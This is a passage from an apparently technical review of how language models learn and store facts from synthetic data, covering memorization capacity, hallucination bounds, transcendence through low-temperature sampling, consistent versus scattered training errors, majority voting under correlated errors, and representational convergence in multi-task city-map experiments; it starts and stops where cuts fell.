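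In a later part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of many sizes on synthetic biographies of up to 20 million people. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing the attributes of 100,000 people would therefore take about 2.3 million weights at the higher rate, or 4.7 million at the lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per weight, so the figure may depend on how researchers measure it.

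Every architecture that Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact. After 100 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Different architectures trained on the same biographies should therefore agree on facts that the text repeats often and differ more on rare ones. Allen-Zhu and Li compared how much each network stored and did not report whether the networks stored the same facts.

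### How guesses change during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed learning step by step. Their standard population had about 64,000 people, each with six independent attributes, including an employer chosen from 500 options. A program wrote a new biography each time a person appeared in training. For each person, the researchers reserved 5 of the 25 sentence templates per attribute for testing, so a network could not score well by memorizing the training sentences.

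They compared the network's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss a model can reach using only how common each answer is and no information about individuals. When predicting a person's employer, such a model gives each company a probability of 1/500, so its loss is log 500, or about 6.2.

The network reached this baseline early in training, once it had learned the range of possible answers. Its loss then stopped falling for a long time before the network began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people, and the plateau also appeared in larger networks and a recurrent design.

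Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words. To name a person's employer, the network has to draw on the person's name, and it had not yet learned to do so. They tested this by restarting training with the attention patterns of an already trained network, and the plateau disappeared.

They also tested networks on 16,000 people who did not appear in training. An ideal model would give each employer a probability of 1/500 for these people, which yields the baseline loss of about 6.2. The network's loss rose above this baseline at about the time it began to learn facts about the people in its training text. A network that put half of its probability on one random company and spread the rest evenly, for example, would have an average loss of about 6.9. The network was still less confident about the new people than about those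 in its training text.

During the plateau, two models should give nearly the same probabilities for an unknown person, even if they trained on separate populations, because both have learned only the range of answers. After the plateau, each model puts more weight on particular answers, and nothing in the synthetic world makes those answers the same for both.

### A prediction about a favourite employer

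The small population of 2,000 people and 20 equally likely employers gives a prediction that nobody seems to have tested. The expected number of people at each company is 100, with a standard deviation of

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7.

By chance, some of the 20 companies will employ more than 100 people and some fewer. The largest will employ about 118, or 5.9 percent of the sample, although each person's true probability of working there is 5 percent.

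If a model's guess about an unknown person follows the frequencies in its training text, its top answer will be the company that appears most often there. Models trained on the same sample would then all give the same top answer, regardless of their seeds. In a second sample, the most common company is again determined by chance and matches the first only 5 percent of the time.

As with the Othello openings, comparing top answers can exaggerate a small difference in probabilities. If every model reproduced the frequencies in its sample exactly, same-sample pairs would give the same top answer for every unknown person. If these models instead drew their answers at random from their probabilities, same-sample pairs would match about 5.05 percent of the time and separate-sample pairs 5 percent.

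Random differences between training runs could easily change which company a model gives the highest probability, because the largest company has on average only four or five more people than the second-largest, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points. Learning the exact frequencies, instead of giving every company 5 percent, lowers a model's average loss on the employer by only about 0.005, from about 3.0. Training may not be precise enough to capture such a small gain.

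The evidence is also mixed on whether guesses follow overall frequencies. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this prediction. It found that as questions became less familiar, fine-tuned models' answers moved towards the overall distribution of answers in the unfamiliar part of their fine-tuning data. But the confident errors that Zucchet and colleagues found do not fit a model that gives every company a probability close to 5 percent. A model that makes such errors may instead be using the answers for people with similar names, giving Tomas Okafor the employer of a Tomas Okoro in the training text. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which training examples influence these guesses.

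Names can influence a model's answers if the data link names to attributes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked each surname to an attribute and varied the strength of the link. When the link was strong, models tended to apply it to people who were not in the training data. Models trained on separate samples should also learn such a link, because it comes from the process that generates the data. A small sample also contains links that arise by chance. If 2,000 people share 1,000 surnames, each surname belongs to about two people, and about one in 20 of these pairs work for the same company.

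The table gives the expected rate at which two models' top guesses about unknown people would match, assuming that one influence dominates.

| What determines the guess | Same-sample pairs | Separate-sample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The most common employer in the sample | Near 100% | 5% |
| The employer of someone with a similar name | Above 5% if both models borrow from the same person | 5% |
| A link between surnames and employers in the generating process | High | High |
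| A learner bias towards certain company names | High | High |
| The seed alone | 5% | 5% |

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) predicts how often models will make plausible but false statements of this kind, called hallucinations. The paper distinguishes systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, from arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch. A model can work out a systematic fact from a rule, but it cannot tell whether an arbitrary statement is true if that statement is absent from its training data.

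The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next true statement will contain a fact missing from the training set. The estimate is the share of training statements whose facts occur exactly once. It works because if one statement is removed at random and its fact occurs nowhere else in the set, that fact would be new to a model trained on the rest.

Suppose the share is 20 percent. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often statements occur, must put about 20 percent of its probability on statements outside its training data. It cannot tell which of them are true, and far more are false than true, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods. Under an assumption that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, Kalai and Vempala prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

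hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

*F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of possible falsehoods and *n* is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. If there are a million documents, the share is 20 percent, calibration is perfect and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the rate is at least 19.3 percent.

The bound holds for any architecture, even if the training data contain no errors. It applies to models that have had only their initial training, since later training can reduce hallucinations but make models less calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing after further training because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

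A bound on how often a model makes false statements does not predict which ones it will make. Two calibrated models could hallucinate equally often and almost never produce the same falsehood, because each spreads its probability over a vast number of statements. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and received three different wrong titles. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

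### Testing the link with biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared in the training data in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, trained on 10,000 lists of film facts such as an actor, a title and a director. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate can be well below the share of facts seen once without contradicting the theorem.

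Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned versions of T5 and GPT-2 on synthetic biographies. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the share seen once ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on sets with more repetition hallucinated less. The exact relation varied with the type of model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

The theorem also implies that a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training a small T5 model. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In GPT-2 models, late repetition instead increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent.

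Miao and Kearns warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often. If an experimenter deliberately creates this sampling quirk by training two models with the same repeated examples, the models might agree more in what they write even though neither knows any additional facts.

### Comparing wrong answers

None of these biography studies compares two models' wrong answers about the same unknown person. Zucchet and colleagues averaged their main learning curves over five seeds and used one seed for the other experiments. Miao and Kearns compared how often different models hallucinated. No published biography experiment appears to have used several seeds for each of several separate populations.

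*Shared Imagination* (2024) comes closer with models trained on natural text. It had one model write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist and asked other models to answer them. The models agreed surprisingly often. This is consistent with the three different dissertation titles, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few answers and its wording may favour one of them. The agreement could come from shared text, similar training methods or clues in the questions.

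Biographies would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could draw ten populations of 2,000 people from the same process, train four small networks with different seeds on each, and ask all 40 networks about the same set of names, none of which appears in any population. If every network answered with the most common employer in its sample, that employer would be the same in only about two of the 45 pairs of populations. Networks trained on two different populations would then agree on every name or on none, so comparing only two populations could be badly misleading.

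The experimenter would also know how many people each company employs in each population. A network that had learned the frequencies in its sample should assign the highest probability to the company with about 118 people in its training data, and lower probabilities to the smaller companies in line with their counts. If networks from all ten populations assigned the highest probability to the same company regardless of these counts, the cause would have to be the learner or an unnoticed pattern in the process that generated the populations.

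## Scattered and consistent errors in the training data

The biographies in those experiments contained no false statements, so the networks' false answers did not come from the text. Ordinary training text does contain falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues consider errors and half-truths inevitable in a large corpus. Whether models trained on such text agree on the truth or on a falsehood depends largely on whether the errors are scattered or consistent.

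### Why fresh samples repeat the same error

Suppose Ada Lindgren works for Harbour Mills, one of 20 companies, but each text about her has a 40 percent chance of naming the right employer. If the writers make independent mistakes, about 40 of every 100 texts name Harbour Mills and about three name each of the other 19 companies. A model that gives the most frequent answer is right, and so is a second model trained on 100 different texts.

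Suppose instead that an old business directory lists her under Northgate Tools, and the mistaken 60 percent of writers all rely on it. Correct texts outnumber incorrect ones in only about 2 percent of samples of 100 texts, and almost never in samples of 1,000. Two models that follow the majority in samples of 100 with no texts in common would agree about 96 percent of the time, nearly always on Northgate Tools. Larger samples would make agreement more likely.

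Both versions have a reporting error, which is the gap between the data distribution and the world. A model that learned either distribution perfectly would give Harbour Mills, the true answer, a probability of 0.4 instead of 1. With scattered errors, however, Harbour Mills is still the most likely answer.

Agreement between separate-sample pairs should be lowest when the truth and a single falsehood are equally common. Chance then determines which has the majority in a sample of 100, so these pairs would match only half the time. Same-sample pairs that followed the majority would always match. If the falsehood's share rose from 0 to 100 percent, separate-sample agreement would fall and then recover, with the models agreeing on the truth before the dip and on the falsehood after it.

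### A majority vote among chess players

Independent mistakes can cancel out so well that a model outperforms everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million weights on chess games from the website Lichess. They limited each network's training data to players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, where a higher rating means a stronger player.

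A network that learns to predict moves learns an average of the players' habits. If *k* players contribute equally in position *x*, and player *i* chooses move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*), the average is

*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*).

A network that draws its moves at random from these probabilities does only as well as the average player, so it cannot beat the best one. It can do better by favouring the most likely moves, and the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours them. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. The proofs in the paper use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

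The table gives an invented example with two players who each find the good move 40 percent of the time but make different blunders.

| Move | First player | Second player | Average | Average at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| First blunder | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Second blunder | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Low temperature works like a majority vote here, and the network chooses the good move more than twice as often as either player. If both players preferred the same blunder, with an average probability of 0.6, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise that probability to 0.98 and make the network worse than the players it learned from.

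The networks trained on games by players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 reached ratings of roughly 1,450 to 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues estimated these ratings from 300 games per network against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. In games played by the weakest network, they found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players' games are often decided by a few blunders that other players would not make.

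The network trained on players rated below 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a stronger player who makes random mistakes, whereas players near 1,500 share more of their weaknesses. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. However, choices would also vary less if players converged on good moves, so this finding does not establish that shared mistakes held the network back.

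If the voting argument is right, separately trained networks will agree more at low temperature whether or not the move they favour is good. In the example with different blunders, two networks that had both learned the average would choose the same move 34 percent of the time at τ = 1 and always at τ near 0. They would also always choose the same move near τ = 0 if the players shared a blunder. So a rise in agreement as the temperature falls is not evidence that the networks have found strong moves.

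### Experts and shared misconceptions

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies the argument to invented facts. The researchers took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people, places and other entities with fictional ones. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts correctly and had false versions of the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on paragraphs by 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. But at a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

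Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. To simulate this, they gave each expert a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each area of knowledge, equal to the expert's accuracy in that area. An expert writes down a fact with probability

α*s* + (1 − α).

At α = 0, experts write about everything, and at α = 1, they never write about an area in which they score 0. With enough experts, the trained network was almost always right even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and accuracy rose with α.

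The published description of this test does not mention giving several experts the same false belief, but the formula can be applied to that case. Suppose one expert in ten knows an area perfectly, and the other nine have a score of 0 and share a misconception. The knowledgeable expert always writes the fact, and each of the others writes the false version with probability 1 − α. The truth is more common in the text if 9(1 − α) is less than 1, which requires α to be above 0.89. Below that value, models trained on separate samples would tend to agree on the misconception. The outcome depends on how often people write a falsehood, which may differ from how many people believe it.

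Experiments with mislabelled images are evidence that the most common answer matters. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The networks also tolerated uneven errors, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any single false label. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes a more consistent error, in which a mislabelled image always received the label of the next class in the list. Accuracy held up when few labels were wrong but collapsed at high error rates, which did not happen when the wrong labels were random.

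### Correct solutions and false rules

A corpus can repeat a false rule as well as a false fact. In the single-author preprint *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on equal numbers of correct and false worked solutions to mathematical problems. Krestnikov measured how each network divided its probability between correct and false solutions, but did not measure agreement between networks.

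One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which equals 2*x* + 15. In the random condition, false solutions contain a plausible but unpredictable mistake, such as 2*x* + 11. In the coherent condition, every false solution to a problem of the same type follows one wrong rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5 here. The random mistakes are scattered over many answers, while the coherent rule gives a single false answer to each problem.

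For each problem, Krestnikov calculated

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σⱼ P(falseⱼ)],

where P is the probability that the network gives to a solution and the sum runs over all the false solutions that the error generator could produce. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent, because half of the solutions are correct. A higher score means that the network favours correct solutions by more than their frequency explains.

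The main corpus gives both a correct and a false solution to each of 5,000 problems. A second corpus gives only one of the two for each problem. The table shows the average aggregate share over four seeds.

| Weights in the network | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
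| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

With random errors, the largest network gave correct solutions about nine percentage points more often than their frequency in the training data explains. A network that has not learned to do the mathematics spreads its probability over many wrong answers, which lowers its score, so the smaller networks' low scores on the main corpus do not show that they preferred false solutions. In a related test, networks trained only on correct solutions should have scored 100 percent. Those with 86 million weights scored 99.7 percent, but those with 3.5 million scored 64.1 percent.

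With coherent errors, the networks showed no preference for the truth. They scored between 43.5 and 48.8 percent on the main corpus, but the false solutions there were slightly shorter, and a network tends to give a shorter string a higher probability because it has fewer characters to predict. On problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length, the networks scored between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

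When Krestnikov made the false rule more common, the networks followed it. The smallest networks assigned a higher probability to the false solution than to the correct one in 72 percent of cases when 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of cases when 80 percent did. Consistent errors also affected the answers that networks generated. At 86 million weights, networks trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, while those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5 percent.

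These results lead to different predictions for pairs of networks. If the errors follow a coherent false rule, two networks trained on separate samples should divide their probability between the truth and the same false answer in about the same way. When both are wrong, they should usually give that answer. If the errors are random, the two networks have seen different mistakes. For a problem with ten equally likely false answers, two independent wrong answers would match about one time in ten. Networks trained on the same sample would probably match more often, because both have seen the same mistake on that problem.

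Krestnikov's results cannot confirm these predictions without further analysis. The four networks in each condition have similar average scores, but they could still favour the truth on different problems.

### Why comparing pairs of solutions exaggerated the effect

The first version of the preprint, from March 2026, relied on pair accuracy. For each problem, Krestnikov compared the correct solution with one false solution and counted how often the network gave the correct one a higher probability per character. This measure favours the truth whenever errors are scattered.

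Suppose that half the solutions given for a problem in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten false ones. A network that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.05. The correct solution is more probable than each false one, so pair accuracy is 100 percent, but the aggregate share is 50 percent. On the main corpus, networks with 86 million weights had a pair accuracy of 87.4 percent and an aggregate share of 59.0 percent.

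The flaw in pair accuracy is most obvious in an experiment where the corpus generator chose at random among several false rules for each type of problem. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, pair accuracy rose from 46.6 to 88.3 percent, but the correct solution's aggregate share of the probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. The additional rules divided the false probability into smaller parts without moving any of it to the correct solution. The rise in pair accuracy therefore does not show that networks favor the truth more strongly when the alternative is more complicated.

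Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that networks prefer truth more strongly when a false system needs a longer description. In the current version, Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that networks of every size prefer truth to random errors and that coherent errors push networks below chance. The below-chance result was an effect of length.

Another experiment used a false rule with a stored list of between one and 64 constants. With one constant, the false rule is as consistent as the others, yet correct solutions had an aggregate share of 62.6 percent in the smallest networks and 55.6 percent in the largest. Networks therefore do not always favor a consistent false rule as much as the true one, and Krestnikov does not establish which properties of a rule make the difference.

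The same problem can arise when an experimenter compares two networks. Two networks that only reproduced the frequencies in their training data would both choose the correct solution over one sampled mistake, so this agreement alone doesn't show that they share a preference for truth.

### False answers that a network can predict

Scattered errors may be hard for a network to learn because there are many of them, or because nothing in the problem indicates which one will appear. Krestnikov tested this by creating false answers to multiplication problems, adding a number from a table of ten to each correct result. In the learnable condition, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one to add. In another condition, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem in a way that the networks did not learn.

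The table gives the aggregate share on new problems of equal solution length. The networks are larger than those in the earlier experiments and use a newer design, Qwen3. Networks with more than a billion weights had only one or two seeds in most conditions.

| How the corpus chooses the false answer | 418 million weights | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
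| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By a rule the networks did not learn | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| By one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| By one coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The correct answer's share was above 50 percent when the networks could not predict the false answer, close to 50 percent when one coherent rule made the false answer predictable, and below 50 percent when one digit of the problem determined the false answer. The rule the networks did not learn was just as fixed as the other two, so in these tests a false rule removed the correct answer's advantage only if the networks could learn it.

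Even with a share below 50 percent, the networks could prefer the correct answer to the particular false answer in the corpus. At 474 million weights, the correct answer had nearly twice the probability of that false answer. Roughly a third of the probability went to other false answers, which suggests that the networks had only partly learned the choice between these two answers. They may also have been less confident in the correct answer for some other reason. The random and learnable corpora contain different problems, so comparing them does not completely isolate the effect of predictability.

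If networks trained on separate samples both learned the rule that produces the false answers, they should give extra probability to the same false answer on problems that neither had seen. In the random condition, nothing in the data would lead them to the same false answer on a new problem, so a shared mistake there would suggest a bias in the learner. This difference would be easy to measure because the experimenter can calculate the rule's false answer to every new problem.

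### Sources that are right or wrong together

In ordinary text, the source of a statement can help a model predict whether it is true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) studies this in a small world of arithmetic. Simulated agents write equations with invented operators, and each equation begins with the agent's name. Every operator has a true and a false meaning, assigned at random. If the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, an agent applying the operator to 3 and 2 writes either 5 or 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning more than 80 percent of the time, and untruthful agents use it less than 20 percent of the time.

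In the main experiment's training data, three agents used all four operators, and another four, D, E, F and G, used only three. D was untruthful on those three, G was truthful, and E and F were mixed. Joshi and colleagues then had a small transformer complete equations in which D, E, F and G used the fourth operator.

The result depended on the three agents who had used every operator. In one version of the world, two of them were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful on every operator. The transformer tended to give G the true answer and D the false one on the fourth operator, although it had never seen either agent use it. Joshi and colleagues call a group of agents who share features in this way a persona. In the other version, each of the three agents was truthful on only two operators. The transformer gave G the false answer, because the agent most similar to G on the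 other three operators was untruthful on the fourth.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can extend truthful behaviour to new cases only if truthful sources form a recognizable group. The model does not need to identify which group is truthful. Chance decides which meaning of each operator counts as true, so the experimenter could swap the labels "true" and "false" without changing any equation. A consistently wrong group of sources would therefore be as useful for prediction as a consistently right one. Like the digit in Krestnikov's experiment, the agent's name lets the network predict when a false answer will appear.

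Networks trained on separate samples from this world should therefore agree about new equations, giving true answers for G and false ones for D. An experimenter who asked about only one of these agents would see only one kind of agreement. In the world without consistent groups, the networks might still agree if they treated the same agents as similar. Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times but changed the operators' definitions each time, so the repeats do not measure agreement between networks in one world.

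Two networks with similar representations could still give different answers. Linear probes on the transformer's last layer could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation. For truthful agent G, they identified the distinguishing digit of the true answer 100 percent of the time and that of the false answer 79 percent of the time. For untruthful agent D, they did so 93 percent of the time for the true answer and 96 percent for the false one. Probes trained to predict the answers of unrelated operators were right less than half the time. The transformer thus seems to calculate both answers and then select one depending on the agent, and another network could calculate the same two answers but select differently.

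This world is simpler than ordinary text in two ways. Every equation names its agent, whereas a language model usually has to infer a text's source from its style or content. Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false meanings about equally difficult, so their experiment does not show what happens when a falsehood is simpler than the truth.

### When more models do not help

If two models might share an error, it seems natural to ask more of them and accept the majority answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves how far this can work when a common cause affects all the voters. Let *S* be the common cause, and let *p*(*S*) be the probability that one voter is right given that cause. If the voters are otherwise independent, then as their number grows,

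P(majority is wrong) → P(*p*(*S*) < ½).

Suppose that each model is right with probability 0.8 on 90 percent of questions, and that a popular misconception reduces this to 0.3 on the other 10 percent. A single model is right 75 percent of the time. A majority vote among many models is right 90 percent of the time, and adding more models will not improve on that. If the misconception reduced each model's accuracy only to 0.6, the vote would approach 100 percent, even though the models would still tend to fail on the same questions. Correlated errors therefore limit the accuracy of a large vote only when their common cause makes most voters wrong.

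The theorem counts each vote as right or wrong, so it applies to picking the most popular answer only when all the wrong voters choose the same wrong answer. When their mistakes are scattered, the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes, as Harbour Mills did with 40 percent.

Training the models on separate samples makes the mistakes caused by sampling quirks independent, so a vote among many models can overcome them. Systematic errors in the data distribution and biases in the learner still affect all the models.

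This may be why the 15 models tested on Colombian law did worse as a group than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes their matching errors to shared misconceptions, often involving an attractive wrong option, and recommends better individual models or access to reliable sources instead of voting. It does not trace the errors to training data.

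## Different tasks about the same world

Separate samples of the same kind of text repeat its systematic errors, as with the mistaken business directory. Models trained on these samples also all learn to give the same kind of answer. An experimenter can remove this second common factor by training each model on a different kind of question about the same hidden world.

Suppose one model is trained only on the distances between towns and another only on the angles. If Ashby is 3 km from Bell and 4 km from Carr, and Bell is 5 km from Carr, the first model's text includes those distances and the second's includes the 90-degree angle at Ashby. The models cannot have copied the same question-answer pair, because no pair appears in both texts. If they still arrange the towns alike in their activations, the real arrangement of the towns is a likely cause, though the architecture and the towns' names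 are also possible causes.

### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

Park ran this test with 5,075 real cities, placed on a flat map by longitude and latitude. Each city has a random number as its name. Seven tasks generate the training text, which consists of rows such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769. The networks never receive the cities' coordinates.

Some tasks determine the map better than others. The last column of the table lists changes to the whole map that would leave every answer to the task in that row the same.

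| Task | Question | Changes that leave the answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Shifting, rotating or mirroring the map |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Shifting, rotating or mirroring |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | The same changes, or enlarging |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Shifting or enlarging |
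| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Doubling the width and halving the height |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group? | Stretching the map in one direction |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | Stretching the map in one direction |

Training a network only on the inside task therefore does not correct a map that is too wide. If the cities were spread equally in both directions, a map three times too wide would still give every inside answer correctly, but its CKA with the true map would be 0.78.

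### One task at a time

Park trained six-layer transformers from scratch, each on one million rows of a single task, with three seeds per task. For every task except crossing, the networks reached high accuracy and a linear probe recovered the cities' coordinates from their activations almost perfectly.

The networks nevertheless arranged the cities differently. Plots of the strongest directions in the activations show threads for the distance task, a curved sheet for the angle task and separate clusters for the compass task. In the fifth layer, the average CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, even excluding the crossing task. Networks trained on the same task with different seeds also varied considerably. These networks seem to have used the same dataset for each task, so this variation does not include the effect of drawing a new dataset.

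High accuracy on a task doesn't make networks learn the same representation. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe show mathematically that deep linear networks can compute the same function with different representations. In the simplest such network, two weight matrices turn an input *x* into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ changes the middle activations from *W*₁*x* to *AW*₁*x* but leaves every output the same.

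More training would probably not have made Park's single-task networks agree, because the arrangement of the cities formed in about the first 15 percent of training and then hardly changed, while accuracy continued to improve.

### Two or three tasks at a time

Park then trained networks on all 21 pairs of tasks and all 35 sets of three. Of the networks with no task in common, there are 105 pairs of two-task networks and 70 pairs of three-task networks. Across these pairs, the average CKA in layers 4 to 6 rose to about 0.85 with two tasks and stayed there with three. In layer 3, it was still rising at three tasks. Two unrelated sets of activations of this size would score only about 0.05.

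Seeds also mattered less. Among the two-task networks that Park compared in detail, those trained on the same pair of tasks with different seeds had an average CKA of at least 0.89. Networks trained on different pairs scored above 0.84, so changing the tasks mattered only slightly more than changing the seed.

Networks trained only on the crossing task stayed near chance, and a probe could not recover the coordinates from them. But networks could learn the task when they were also trained on any of the other six. Park suggests that the other task leads the network to represent the coordinates, which it can then use for the crossing task.

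This failure also provides an accidental control. The networks trained on crossing alone had the same architecture and city names as the others, yet their CKA with the others was near zero. A shared architecture and shared names therefore do not produce high similarity by themselves. The control is imperfect, because a network that has learned so little may barely distinguish the cities.

### What else the networks had in common

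No two tasks contain the same question-answer pair, but their datasets might use the same combinations of cities. Angle and triangle area, for example, both take three cities. Park describes drawing the combinations at random and does not say whether each task got its own. The paper's reproducibility statement gives 42 as the seed for all datasets and training runs, although the comparisons between seeds must have used other values for training. If both tasks' generators started from 42, they may have drawn the same sets of three cities.

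Reusing triples would give both networks the same chance gaps in their data, such as a city that appears unusually rarely. It would not reveal any answers, since an area cannot be worked out from an angle alone. Park has published the data, so anyone can count the overlap. There are about 22 billion possible triples, so two independent samples of a million should have about 46 in common. Distance and compass, which both take two cities, should share about 7 percent of their pairs by chance.

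All the networks also used the same city names, and spelling affected the representations. Cities whose numbers begin with zero formed separate clusters, perhaps because ordinary numbers in the answers never begin with zero. Park left these cities out of the comparisons. Giving each network a new random set of names would remove any remaining effect of spelling, as long as the experimenter matched the activations by city instead of by name.

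The amount of data is harder to rule out as an explanation for the alignment. Every network processed 42 million rows in training, but each task contributed one million different rows. A three-task network had three times as many distinct rows as a single-task network and repeated each one a third as often. Park argues that task diversity, not just the quantity of data, drives the alignment, because the single-task networks also solved their tasks and their representations had settled. Training single-task networks on three million different rows would test this directly.

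Part of the rise in CKA may also come from networks representing the same shared information more strongly. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which uses the same kind of city world, reports that all the networks contain a linear map of the world and that training on several tasks makes this map larger relative to the rest of the representation. CKA gives extra weight to directions with higher variance. Suppose two networks share a map with two directions, each network has ten further directions of its own, and all twelve have a variance of 1. Their CKA is 2/12, or 0.17. If both networks double the scale of the map, which raises its variance to 4 in each direction, CKA rises to 32/42, or 0.76, although neither has learned anything new. CCA would give the same score before and after.

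All of Park's networks have the same transformer design, except for a wider version used only in the later experiments on new cities. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a recurrent network would arrange the cities in the same way. The study also has no altered-world control, such as a map with the cities' positions swapped.

### Do more tasks leave fewer solutions?

Park presents the result as evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, one of the three reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence. Every representation that works for both distance and angle also works for distance alone, so adding a task can shrink the set of adequate representations but can't enlarge it.

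However, a smaller set of representations is not necessarily more uniform. Suppose three representations work for a task and two of them are nearly identical. If a second task rules out one of those two, the remaining pair is further apart than the original three were on average. The argument also does not cover networks with no task in common. If one network needs a representation that works for distance and angle, and another needs one that works for compass and perimeter, a good map would suit both, but each may also have many suitable representations that would not work for the other.

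The crossing task shows a further limitation. Any network that solves crossing and distance together also solves crossing, so crossing alone has at least as many solutions as the pair. But networks learned crossing only when they were trained on a second task as well. It therefore matters which representations training can reach, as well as how many would work.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) work out when a network should learn one shared representation rather than a separate solution for each task. In their setting, *d* hidden bits generate the observed data, and each task is a function of the data. A network can calculate each answer directly, or it can first recover the hidden bits and calculate every answer from them. Both methods fit the data perfectly, so performance on the tasks cannot show which one a network uses.

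Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the learner is biased toward simple functions. They write each bit as +1 or −1 and each function as a polynomial. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ has degree 1 and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has degree 3. The total complexity of a solution is the sum of the degrees of its parts.

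For a single task, the direct route never costs more than the route through a shared representation. For several tasks, the shared representation has to be learned only once, and

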